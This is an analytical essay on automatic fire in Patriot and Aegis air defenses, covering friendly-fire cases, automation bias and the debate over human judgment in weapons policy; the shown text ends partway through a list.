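4. If a ballistic missile will land within 500 metres of the port or the base, or another track is heading for one of them, give it that place's priority. Otherwise do not fire.
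5. If a ballistic missile has priority 1, fire two interceptors, look, and fire two more if it survives. If it has priority 2, fire one, look, and fire two more if it survives.
6. If any other hostile track has a priority, fire one, look, and fire one more if it survives.
7. If ten or fewer interceptors are left, fire only at priority 1 threats.
8. If the threat is a ballistic missile, launch automatically after showing it to the crew for five seconds. Otherwise wait for approval.

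The battery has 13 interceptors when three tracks arrive in turn.

| Track | Launches | Settings responsible |
|---|---|---|
| A: ballistic missile predicted to hit the port | Two, automatically. The missile is destroyed and 11 interceptors remain | Priority and shot count (rules 4 and 5), mode (rule 8) |
| B: ballistic missile predicted to land 300 metres outside the base | One, automatically. The missile survives, and the battery does not fire again | The 500-metre margin (rule 4) caused the launch, and the reserve (rule 7) prevented the other two |
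| C: small aircraft from friendly territory, with no reply, heading for the port | None | Identification and zone (rules 2 and 3) |

The person who wrote rule 5 may believe that the system will fire up to three interceptors at every missile heading for the base, which at p = 0.7 would leave a 2.7% chance that the missile gets through. It fired only one at missile B, which leaves a 30% chance. The commander may have wanted this, since the first shot reduces the risk most and the reserve is meant to prevent later shots, but someone reading either rule alone couldn't tell that B would get only one.

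The order of arrival also matters. If B comes first, the battery fires one interceptor at it and then two more, which leaves ten. It can still fire two at A because A has priority 1, so the same two missiles get five shots instead of three.

Track C could be a private plane with a broken transponder or a drone launched by agents behind the lines, and the rules leave the crew to decide which. If an operator relabels the track hostile, rule 6 recommends one interceptor. The reserve requirement permits the launch because the port has priority 1, but rule 8 requires someone to approve it.

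### Seconds gained and errors caught

Automatic mode saves the time a person needs to approve a launch, but this matters only when the delay would reduce the number of launches that fit in the window. In the earlier case, with a 60-second window and a 35-second firing cycle, assume that the software decides almost at once. In automatic mode with no override delay, it can launch at 0 and 35 seconds. If a person takes *a* seconds to approve each launch, the second comes at 35 + 2*a* seconds, so both fit if *a* is no more than 12.5. An operator who approves the whole engagement once, including any second shot, can take up to 25 seconds.

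If requiring approval makes a crew too slow for a second launch, the crew can still fire a salvo of three. At p = 0.7, this protects as well as firing one interceptor and then two more if it misses, but uses almost twice as many interceptors on average.

On the other side are the errors that a person might catch. Let g be the share of the software's proposed launches that are aimed at something friendly, and h the extra chance that a person stops such a launch when approval is required. Let F be the harm from firing at a friendly aircraft, V the damage from a leaker, and d the rise in the chance of a leaker that approval causes. Requiring approval does more good than harm if

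g × h × F > (1 − g) × d × V.

Suppose h is 0.5 and d is 0.06. In a heavy raid, where one proposed launch in a thousand is a mistake, requiring approval is worthwhile only if hitting a friendly aircraft is at least 120 times as bad as letting a missile through. In a tense peacetime, where half of the proposed launches might be mistakes, it is worthwhile even if hitting a friendly aircraft is only an eighth as bad as letting a missile through. The same crew with the same software should therefore use different modes in the two situations.

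This supports Montgomery's case for automatic fire under heavy missile attack. It also supports the Navy's practice of requiring approval on a peacetime patrol, unless the delay would almost certainly lose the ship. The hardest case is between these two, when many friendly aircraft are flying and a real attack could begin at any moment. A rule set can then do as rule 8 does and allow automatic fire only at tracks that are hard to confuse with an aircraft.

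The numbers in this comparison are guesses, and h is the hardest to estimate. It depends on what the crew can see that the software has not taken into account. If the crew has only the software's label to go by, h may be close to zero, and requiring approval adds delay for almost no benefit.

### When settings go out of date

A rule can become wrong if the enemy changes weapons. Rule 1 classifies a track as a ballistic missile if its speed is above 1 km per second. A rocket with a range of 80 km arrives at only about 0.89 km per second, by the formula in the first section. If the enemy starts using such rockets, the software will treat them as "other" tracks, fire one interceptor at a time, and wait for approval that may come too late.

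Friendly traffic also changes the balance. If relief flights begin landing near the port and the share of mistaken launches rises from one in a thousand to one in a hundred, approval becomes worthwhile when hitting an aircraft is 12 times as bad as a leaker, rather than 120 times. A firing mode that was suitable before the flights began may then be too dangerous.

New equipment can distort a setting in the same way. According to the U.S. Army, a Patriot launcher holds four of the older PAC-2 interceptors or 16 PAC-3s, so a battery of eight launchers holds 32 PAC-2s or 128 PAC-3s. A reserve of eight interceptors is a quarter of the PAC-2 stock but a sixteenth of the PAC-3 stock.

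Some events should prompt a review before anything goes wrong. Montgomery says that a ship should update its doctrine statements whenever it moves to another region. A change in the alert level, a new air corridor, a software update or the relocation of a defended unit is just as good a reason. During operations, the staff should look for these signs:

- Operators keep overriding the same rule or relabelling the same kind of track.
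- Batteries give different identities to the same aircraft. The 1987 manual warned that this would happen often if they used different scoring sets or zones.
- More tracks than usual stay unknown, or more engagements stop at the reserve limit.
- Threats arrive with speeds, heights or directions close to the limits in the rules.
- Something lands in a place that is missing from the map, such as a new camp or hospital.

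Patriot had tools for part of this work even then. The battalion could retrieve and compare each battery's settings to find any still using yesterday's zones. The 1997 manual also recommended rehearsing a mission on the system's built-in simulator to find weaknesses in the defense. Recorded tracks from recent raids would be a good test of changed settings, because correcting one error can cause another. For example, lowering the speed limit in rule 1 to 800 metres per second would catch the 80 km rocket but also bring the limit within reach of the fastest military jets. The software might then classify one of those jets in a steep dive as a ballistic missile and fire at it after five seconds.

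## Supervising automatic fire and recognising its errors

The last section used a guess for h, the extra chance that a person stops a mistaken launch when approval is required. The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides some evidence. American Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. People took part in both engagements but did not stop either one.

### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

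A Royal Air Force Tornado was descending toward its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq while a Patriot crew watched for Iraqi ballistic missiles. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the crew's display showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, flying straight at the battery. The system interrogated the track and got no friendly reply. The crew fired in self-defense, as its rules of engagement allowed.

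The software identified such missiles by their flight profile and the lack of a friendly reply. Because its criteria covered the many types available worldwide, they also fitted a Tornado beginning its descent. The British board of inquiry concluded that the criteria should have been much narrower and based on the known threat from Iraq.

The battery did not identify the Tornado as friendly because of problems with both its own equipment and the aircraft's. Coalition aircraft used an unencrypted code, Mode 1, and an encrypted one, Mode 4. The battery had not loaded the Mode 1 codes, and McCarthy (2013) points out in *A System Theoretic Safety Analysis of Friendly Fire Prevention* that it therefore depended on a single source of identification. Its Mode 4 interrogator worked, but the Tornado's transponder had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. Ground crew had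 checked the transponder before the flight and the navigator had checked the switches, so the airmen had no reason to suspect it.

The battery was also still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, and it reached its battalion only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider view of the airspace would probably have helped the crew recognise the Tornado. The aircraft's return procedures did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were.

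Accounts differ on how long the crew had. The Ministry of Defence says they had about one minute and that the software would probably have reclassified the track if they had waited, because the aircraft's path was changing. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a US Army Research Laboratory report, gives less than 10 seconds. Hawley uses this as an example of the time available against ballistic missiles, although the software had not classified the Tornado as one. The two figures may start from different moments, but neither source says so. The crew could realistically have waited only if the Ministry's figure is right.

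The battery's mode is also uncertain, because none of the following accounts states outright whether it was automatic or semi-automatic. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the battery was in "autonomous mode", which sounds like automatic fire, but the British summary uses "autonomously" to describe a battery working without its normal links to headquarters. The summary also says that the crew launched the missile, which suggests semi-automatic mode. However, Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, writes that a precaution taken after this shootdown allowed batteries to "remain in automatic engagement mode", which suggests that they had been using it before.

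The American and British inquiries emphasised different causes. US Central Command blamed the aircraft's transponder and found no negligence by the Patriot crew, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board listed eight contributing factors, five of which concerned Patriot's criteria, rules, training, procedures and isolation. Both inquiries found that the Patriot crew had followed its rules, so stricter compliance would not have prevented the shootdown.

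### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

After the first shootdown, commanders had the batteries put their launchers on standby. The software could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone readied a launcher. Commanders apparently wanted a second look at each track before any launch.

Eleven days after the Tornado was lost, U.S. missiles shot down an F/A-18 that Lieutenant Nathan White was flying back to his carrier from central Iraq. The two public accounts are Central Command's summary, as reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), and Hawley's.

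| | Central Command's summary | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the radars detected | The F/A-18, which two batteries and a command center took for an Iraqi missile | A false ballistic missile track caused by radar interference |
| How the launch happened | The command center ordered two missiles launched | The tactical director ordered launchers made ready, and the first available one fired |
| Mode | Not given | Automatic, against ballistic missiles |
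| Discipline | None warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director |

The rows on discipline are compatible, since the Army may have rejected the recommendation. The rows on the launch are harder to reconcile. According to Hawley, the director only wanted the batteries to prepare, and either did not know that they were in automatic mode or forgot. To fire in that mode, the software needed a hostile track and a ready launcher. The launchers had not been ready while on standby, so making them ready while the false track was on the screen had the same effect as an order to fire. The interceptor then searched for the nonexistent missile and found the F/A-18 instead.

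NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown* reports that the investigation found violations of standard launch procedures, but the public summary did not specify which. Hawley thinks the crews did what the Army had trained them to do.

In Central Command's version, each report of a missile made the others more believable. The second battery's report should have counted for much less if both had the same cause. Suppose that there are 4,500 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, and that a battery correctly labels 99% of missiles but also labels one aircraft in 10,000 as a missile. These error rates are illustrative. After one report, the odds that the track is a missile are

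(0.99 ÷ 0.0001) ÷ 4,500 = 2.2 to 1,

or 69%. A second, fully independent report raises this to more than 99.99%. If the same interference or the same flight path fooled both batteries, it stays at 69%. The crews may have been reasoning as if they had the first kind of confirmation when they had the second.

### Nine missiles among 41,000 sorties

The Defense Science Board (2005) reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war and judged its missile defense a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending. Other sensors confirmed that eight of the engagements succeeded, and the ninth probably did. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, and some 60 Patriot batteries were watching them. The Board estimated that the batteries had millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

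The Board found three main shortfalls. First, Mode 4 identification had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, the different air-defense systems did not share and match their tracks reliably, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot operated largely automatically, with crews trained to trust the software, which suited heavy missile attacks better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Board recommended fixing Mode 4, giving returning aircraft safe corridors, and giving operators more control. It also counted a third friendly-fire incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

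Hawley gives the number of American Patriot engagements as 11, of which two were shootdowns of friendly aircraft, or 18%. The same two errors amount to only one in 20,500 sorties. With so few missiles, even a rare error makes up a large share of the engagements. If the software fires at every missile and at a fraction f of friendly sorties, the share of engagements aimed at friendly aircraft is

41,000f ÷ (9 + 41,000f).

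To bring this share below 1%, f would have to be below about one in 450,000. With 900 incoming missiles instead of nine, the original error rate would have given a share of 0.2%. The 18% therefore depends on the number of incoming missiles as well as on Patriot's error rate, so a planner cannot apply it to another war. It is also imprecise, because it comes from only 11 engagements and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5% to 48%.

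Still, it gives a rough value for g, the share of mistaken launches in the last section's comparison of modes. With the same illustrative h of 0.5 and d of 0.06, approval would have been worthwhile in Iraq even if shooting down a friendly aircraft were only about half as bad as letting a missile through. With h at 0.05, shooting down a friendly aircraft would have to be more than five times as bad for approval to be worthwhile.

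### How operators become monitors

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist, led the Army Research Laboratory's study of why the Army got into this position. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) describes how automation changes the operator's job. An operator who runs each engagement by hand has to understand the tracks to do so. When software runs the engagements, the operator has to follow what it is doing and intervene when it goes wrong. Operators then tend to lose track of the situation, and their skills decay because they use them less.

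A monitor also has very little to do most of the time. Up to 40 American batteries were deployed for 30 days, so 11 engagements come to about one for every 110 days a battery spent in the field. Major General Michael Vane, who asked for the study, described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In that minute the crew has to work out what is happening before it can judge whether the software is right.

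Training could have helped, but the Army's own board found that it emphasised rote drills, which a crew could pass without ever having to reject a wrong label. Such a crew can veto the software's choice but has not learned when to, so the choice stands. Hawley concludes that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automatic in practice, whatever its official mode. The value of h from the last section is then close to zero.

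Hawley puts much of the blame on decisions made years earlier. Patriot's developers adapted its automatic mode from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear warheads at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. In automatic mode, Patriot's crews had few chances to influence an engagement. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified tracks, but the developers did not fully fix the problem and the Army did not cover it in training. Everyone assumed that operators would compensate, and no test checked whether they could. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army cut training and used less experienced crews.

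Hindsight may have biased this account. Hawley had drafted a warning about Patriot's automation in 1992, and the two shootdowns seemed to prove him right. The strongest support came later, from a 2006 operational test in which crews using new software again shot at simulated friendly aircraft too often. But by Hawley's own account, the test unit had trained badly, so the result is weak evidence of what a well-trained crew would do.

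His team's recommendations in 2004 were to redesign the operators' role so that soldiers made the firing decisions, and to develop more expert crews. In 2017 he gave three conditions for using such systems prudently:

- Users accept that the system makes mistakes, and learn from experience when to trust it.
- Crews build up expertise over time on hard cases, including ones nobody has warned them about.
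- Developers test designs with users early enough to change them, instead of leaving this until the system is nearly finished.

Hawley thinks automatic fire is clearly necessary against large missile attacks, in which a crew that keeps interfering could also lose the battle.

### What the Army changed

After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force first responded by withdrawing Patriot's authority to fire, even in self-defense, unless an Air Force controller approved. A ballistic missile often left too little time to ask for approval, so this effectively took Patriot out of the war. No more missiles came, so nobody learned how much harm the restriction would have done. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar restrictions were still in force.

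The Army's longer-term changes included new software and a test of a battalion-level fire coordination center, modelled on the combat information center of an Aegis ship. The center was meant to move firing decisions from two people in a van to a larger team with better information. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions and taught crews to question the software's labels, using cases like those of 2003.

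An Army evaluation concluded that operating the new software required more than the existing training standard provided. In 2017, Hawley found that courses were still not much longer, that soldiers still changed jobs before becoming truly proficient, and that similar errors still occurred in tests when events departed from the script.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, tested it with 80 students in a simple flight simulator. Half had a computer aid that monitored the instruments, recommended actions and was usually right. Students with the aid missed about 41% of the problems it failed to mention, while students without it missed about 3% of those problems. Those with the aid also followed its wrong recommendations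 about 65% of the time, even though the other instruments, which they knew were reliable, contradicted it.

A later experiment came closer to fire control. In *Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007), 18 people matched weapons to targets under time pressure, using software that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. They decided faster when the software was right. When the 80% version was wrong, accuracy fell more if it had recommended a choice than if it had only organised the information. The 60% version hurt performance in both forms.

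In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or enemy, with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this overreliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short familiarisation course could therefore make a crew trust the system more without making them better at spotting its errors.

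None of these experiments can give a value of h for Patriot. The participants were not missile crews, and nobody's life was at stake. A trained crew should know its instruments better than a student, but it often has no second instrument that is known to be right. Software errors were also far more common in the second experiment than they are in air defense. If people check less as a system becomes more reliable, a crew that sees one error in several years may be even less prepared for it than the participants were, though this is an extrapolation. The direction of the effect transfers to Patriot better than its size does, because all three tasks, like approving a launch, involved accepting or rejecting a machine's advice.

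### When the sensors are right and the people are wrong

On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded a climbing aircraft with a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending toward the ship. One operator had reported a military code, which may have come from another aircraft still on the ground. The captain authorised firing about seven minutes after the airliner took off.

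The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado trusted the software's wrong classification. The Vincennes crew misidentified the airliner themselves, although they had better data on their screens and several times as long to decide. Investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led them to fit the data to a hostile aircraft. Having more time and leaving the decision to a person are therefore not enough if nobody rechecks the data. Reading the altitude twice, a few seconds apart, would have shown that the aircraft was climbing.

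Hawley notes that specialists in human error discussed this case widely at the time, but that it never appeared in 20 years of the Army's human-factors documents on Patriot.

### Friendly fire since 2024

A more recent American loss also resulted from human decisions. Late on 21 December 2024 GMT, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two interceptors at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first hit its target after both airmen had ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's crew mistook the aircraft for cruise missiles fired by the Houthis, who had just attacked the carrier group.

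The Navy's investigation blamed the commanding officer's decision to shoot, so this was not a case of automatic fire. But failing equipment had affected what he knew. The ship's friend-or-foe system and its data link had been breaking down for weeks, and the people on watch did not know the friend-or-foe system was not working. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that they thought all friendly aircraft had already landed and had the two jets labelled as unknown. The cruiser had operated with the carrier group on only seven of the previous 45 days.

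The battle watch captain gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes after the first report that something was wrong. The Navy later found that the friend-or-foe fault affected other ships too. Since the incident, it has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis problems and started 15 training initiatives.

In the other case, three American F-15Es were shot down over Kuwait on 1 March 2026, US time, and all six airmen ejected safely. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to "Kuwaiti air defenses", which many readers would take to mean ground-based missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* then reported that at least one Kuwaiti fighter was thought to have shot them down. EurAsian Times' *Hornet Downs Eagles* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal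 report that a single pilot had launched three missiles. These later accounts rely on unnamed sources, and CENTCOM declined to comment during its investigation. If they are right, the incident provides no evidence about automatic ground fire.

### Checks that take seconds

A supervisor with ten seconds has time to ask a few questions chosen beforehand, but not to review the whole engagement. Each question addresses a failure in one of the cases.

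| Question | Reason to ask it |
|---|---|
| Is the track climbing, descending and changing speed as its label implies? | The Vincennes crew reported a descent while the aircraft was climbing |
| Apart from the missing reply, what suggests that it is hostile? | The Tornado's transponder had failed |
| Has our interrogator received a valid reply from any aircraft in the last few minutes? | The Gettysburg's crew did not know that its system was faulty |
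| Has a different kind of sensor seen it? | Two Patriot batteries made the same mistake about the F/A-18 |
| What will the software do if I give this order, or no order? | Making a launcher ready in automatic mode could fire it |
| How long until the last useful launch? | The Tornado's label would probably have changed |

Checking a track against another sensor can by itself change the decision. Suppose a separate sensor detects 80% of real missiles and wrongly confirms 5% of false tracks. If it confirms the earlier track, which had a 69% chance of being a missile, that chance rises to 97%. If it does not detect it, the chance falls to about 32%.

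The last question, how much time remains before the final useful launch, determines whether the crew has time to ask the others. With 40 seconds left, a doubtful crew can wait and watch the track, but with three seconds left it needs a default set in advance. That default could be to fire at a ballistic missile heading for a city but to hold fire at an apparent anti-radiation missile when friendly aircraft are landing nearby. A battery may also be able to protect itself from an anti-radiation missile by switching off its radar, though it would lose its other tracks.

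### Checks to make beforehand

Most of the errors in these cases were easier to prevent than to recognise in the final seconds. Before operations, a supervisor should check the classification criteria against the missiles the enemy has and the routes that friendly aircraft will fly. As with the recorded raids in the last section, replaying recorded friendly flights can find a fault but cannot prove that the software is safe enough. Even if the software mislabelled none of 41,000 recorded sorties, the true error rate could be as high as one in 13,700, at 95% confidence. In the Iraq example, it had to be below one in 450,000.

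Identification needs an end-to-end test. After the Tornado was lost, the head of RAF Strike Command recommended that every aircraft exchange a challenge and reply with a control authority after take-off, and that the cockpit warn of every kind of transponder failure. The battery should confirm that it has loaded the current codes and can read them from a real aircraft. The battery also needs a rule for what it may engage if it loses its link to headquarters. McCarthy adds that there must be a second means of identification and a way to end an engagement after launch.

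Crews should rehearse orders in each combination of mode and launcher status. If the order "ready" can cause a launch in any of them, the battalion should change the order or the software. Crews should also rehearse cease-fire orders and time them. On the Gettysburg, the second missile left about a minute after the first, so a team that takes five minutes to order a cease-fire would be too late to stop it.

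The battalion can measure h in a simulator. Instructors can insert friendly aircraft that the software wrongly labels as missiles, without telling the crew which raids contain them. They should use the same errors in both modes, compare how many mistaken launches the crew stops, and count how often it blocks correct ones. Small trials give only a rough estimate. If a crew stops 10 of 20 mistaken launches, its true rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. But if it stops none of 20, the commander has good reason not to count its approval as a safeguard.

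## Judging whether advance rules amount to human judgment over each engagement

In automatic mode, a battery can fire at a missile that no person has considered, although someone considered missiles of that kind when writing the rules. Whether this amounts to human judgment over the engagement depends on what the person must have judged.

A person judges a class of cases by deciding what to do whenever certain features occur together, as in the earlier invented rule of firing two interceptors at any ballistic missile heading for the port. Judging a particular case means deciding about one track, using whatever anyone can find out about it. Suppose a rule-setter knows that one in a thousand tracks meeting the criteria will be an aircraft, and accepts that rate to stop the other 999. That decision covers the whole class, so nobody has judged the particular track that is an aircraft.

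Human review of an individual engagement helps only if it adds information that the rule leaves out, early enough to use. A person at the console who has only the radar track can do no better than a well-made rule. But when a call to an air-traffic controller would reveal that the track is a returning aircraft, the rule cannot replace the call. An operator who approves a launch only because of the software's label is not judging the track.

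### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, governs how the US military develops and uses weapons that can select their own targets. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate", although it uses the word nearly two dozen times, according to Deveraux's US Army War College monograph *A Human-Centric Framework* (2026).

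The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. A particular flight of enemy aircraft is a specific group, but a general class or type of target, such as "any ballistic missile heading for the port", is not. A person who writes a rule for that class has therefore not selected a target in the directive's sense. This makes a battery in automatic mode an autonomous weapon, even though people wrote all its rules.

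The directive allows such weapons and does not require a person to approve each launch. Most of them need approval from three senior officials before formal development and from three again before fielding. Supervised defensive systems are exempt from this review if they meet four conditions:

- Operators can step in and end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs.
- The targets are materiel, meaning equipment and not people.
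- The purpose is local defense against attacks that leave little time or arrive in overwhelming numbers.
- The system protects an installation with personnel or a crewed platform, such as a ship.

A separate exemption covers the defense of deployed drones and uncrewed vessels. Exempt systems must still meet the standard of human judgment and the requirements for testing and training.

These conditions fit Patriot and Aegis in their usual roles, but the directive does not specify whether a town counts as an installation with personnel or how to treat an occupied aircraft. The first condition also assumes that an operator can intervene effectively. In the 2003 shootdowns, crews had the means to intervene but little basis for doing so, and a system with a stop button may meet the definition while offering little protection.

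### Revisions since 2023 and the UN talks

In April 2026, the Pentagon revised a targeting doctrine without announcing it, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The revised doctrine anticipates systems in which AI initiates actions while people monitor them, and states that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. A Pentagon official responded that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions", which the 2023 directive does not require.

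In June a presidential memorandum gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon met the early September deadline, so a reviewer should confirm which version of the policy applies. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued in July that the definitions needed updating because people could not agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant.

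International rules are less advanced. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers, has no protocol on autonomous weapons. On 4 September 2026, a group of government experts agreed on elements for a possible instrument but left its legal form open, according to Prompt Media's *ONU discută reglementarea armelor autonome bazate pe inteligență artificială* (2026). In Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), campaigners then asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol.

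About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, the Greek outlet InfoCom reported. The convention's review conference ended early on 21 November with a two-year mandate for the experts to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. It wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A battery that fires only at missiles would probably be restricted rather than banned, unless its behaviour was too hard to predict. States have not yet agreed on what the restrictions would be, so a commander setting firing rules now cannot rely on the UN talks to define sufficient human control.

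### The case for judgment in advance

When a missile crosses the last 100 km in 40 seconds, an operator has no time to think carefully about the value of the target, the risk to nearby aircraft or the need for a reserve. A planner working weeks earlier has time to consider all three, and can draw on lawyers, test results and colleagues who can object. On this view, the planner's judgment deserves more weight than that of an operator with ten seconds.

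In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) develops this into a procedure based on the advance care directive, a document in which patients record the treatments they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would likewise prepare an *advance control directive* for a system that has to act too fast for people to follow, or while out of contact with them.

How a directive is prepared matters more than the signature on it. A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts slows fast engagements down in simulation and works through each decision. The team uses this work to define the actions the system may take and the conditions that trigger them. The directive describes the weapon, the setting in which it may operate, the authorised missions, the commander's goals and acceptable risks, and who is responsible for what. It also requires records for later review.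 By this standard, a Patriot battalion's list of zones and priorities would be only part of a directive, because it does not include the reasons for the settings or the tests behind them.

Devitt holds commanders responsible only if they decided freely, understood the situation, were capable of making the decision and could reasonably foresee its consequences. A commander who received only selected facts would not meet these conditions. Devitt acknowledges that care directives have often failed to improve outcomes for patients, because illnesses develop in ways that nobody discussed. She answers that designers can limit a machine to a few functions that people can plan for. This answer suits missile defense better than ground combat, since a ballistic missile in flight can do far fewer things than a soldier in a street.

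In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Horowitz (2025) draws on American policy, specifically Directive 3000.09, which his Pentagon office rewrote. He says the phrase "human in the loop" was deliberately left out. He takes appropriate judgment to mean an informed human decision before the use of force, with someone accountable for it. His example is Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships at close range. A commander authorises its use, and an operator switches it to automatic mode when there are too many threats to handle manually. Horowitz counts both decisions as human judgment, although neither person chooses the individual targets.

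Horowitz also compares automatic weapons with ordinary ones, such as a radar-guided missile that a pilot fires at a distant aircraft and may be unable to call back. He says the United States rejects the standard of "meaningful human control" because it implies a degree of supervision that many existing guided weapons, and all unguided ones, lack. Anyone who demands continuous control over an interceptor must therefore explain why a conventional missile or artillery shell doesn't need it.

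Deveraux extends the argument to the whole process of engagement. People design the weapon, decide where to put it, set its limits and switch it on, so he thinks a policy that looks only at the final seconds misses most of their involvement. He proposes four requirements:

1. The people who plan and operate the system have training and certification for it.
2. Policy says which commander may authorise its use.
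3. Orders limit the targets, the area and the time.
4. Units report and investigate mistaken engagements and pass on what they learn.

If a unit meets these requirements, its planning supplies the necessary judgment. Deveraux adopts Robert Work's standard that a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack is enough if the weapon's later actions follow directly from it. For air defense, he acknowledges that human oversight during the engagement "might not be as meaningful as advertised". He concludes that people do their most important work beforehand, when they set the parameters and decide when to activate the system.

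### The case for control over each attack

Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, reach the opposite conclusion about the same weapons. They catalogued automated features in 28 air defense systems and studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that as designers gave more tasks to software, operators moved from actively controlling the system to passively supervising it, leaving the operators with "minimal but impossibly complex roles". An operator may only have to notice the rare wrong decision, but doing so requires understanding the software, the airspace and the track within seconds.

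Bode and Watts call such control meaningless because operators cannot deliberate, and because each new automated function leaves them less to control. They add that armed forces have come to treat operators' small role as normal without openly deciding that it was acceptable. If states later write "meaningful human control" into a treaty, they may use existing air defenses as the model and so approve the arrangement that needs correcting.

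Bode and Watts therefore want human control at the moment a weapon is used, and set three conditions for it. Operators must understand how the system makes targeting decisions, including its known weaknesses, know enough about their situation, and be able to question the system's choice instead of trusting it automatically. They should also be able to abort an engagement. Bode and Watts want international law to prohibit weapons that cannot meet these conditions.

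The legal argument for human control over each engagement rests on the duties of parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate civilian harm and take feasible precautions. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. A planner can weigh the usual consequences of hitting a missile over a suburb, but only someone with current information can know that an airliner is passing behind it.

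Bode and Watts's study covers four systems with known disasters, so it can show how supervision fails but not how often. It also leaves out successful interceptions, which would have shown what the same automation prevented. Its account of the operator's job is stronger evidence because it matches what Hawley found in the Army's own crews.

### How each side answers the other

Defenders of advance judgment can accept almost everything Bode and Watts say about operators. They can argue that if supervision in the last seconds is weak, commanders should put more effort into the rules and rely less on the operator to intervene. Strict conditions at the moment of use can also get people killed. If a crew needs 20 seconds to understand and question a track but has only ten left to launch a useful interceptor, it can meet the conditions only by letting the missile through. Defenders can also cite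 Horowitz's comparison, in which a guided missile leaves its operator no more control after launch than an automatic battery does.

A pilot who fires at a distant aircraft and a crew that switches Phalanx to automatic both give up control after launch, but only the pilot has judged a particular target. The pilot has usually chosen that aircraft, or at least that formation, while the crew has chosen a period of time and an area of sky.

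A more serious objection to Deveraux's framework is that it defines human control too broadly. He wants the Pentagon to redefine the loop to include all decisions about design and use, which would rule out "the possibility of a weapon not being under human control". Every weapon that people built and switched on would then qualify, whether they deployed it carefully or recklessly. His four requirements are the useful part of the proposal because they can distinguish careful deployments from reckless ones, since a unit can lack training or clear limits. The proposal would be stronger without the redefinition.

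Bode and Watts also face a problem, because an operator who meets all three conditions may still have only the radar track that the rule has already used. The quality of the operator's decision would then depend on the rule. Bode and Watts themselves say that better training cannot fully restore control.

### A test for a particular engagement

Each side has identified something the other's standard lacks. A reasonable test is that advance rules amount to human judgment over an engagement if five conditions hold for that engagement:

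1. The rule-setter could foresee this kind of case.
2. The rule-setter knew how often the rule would go wrong.
3. The authorization had limits in time and place.
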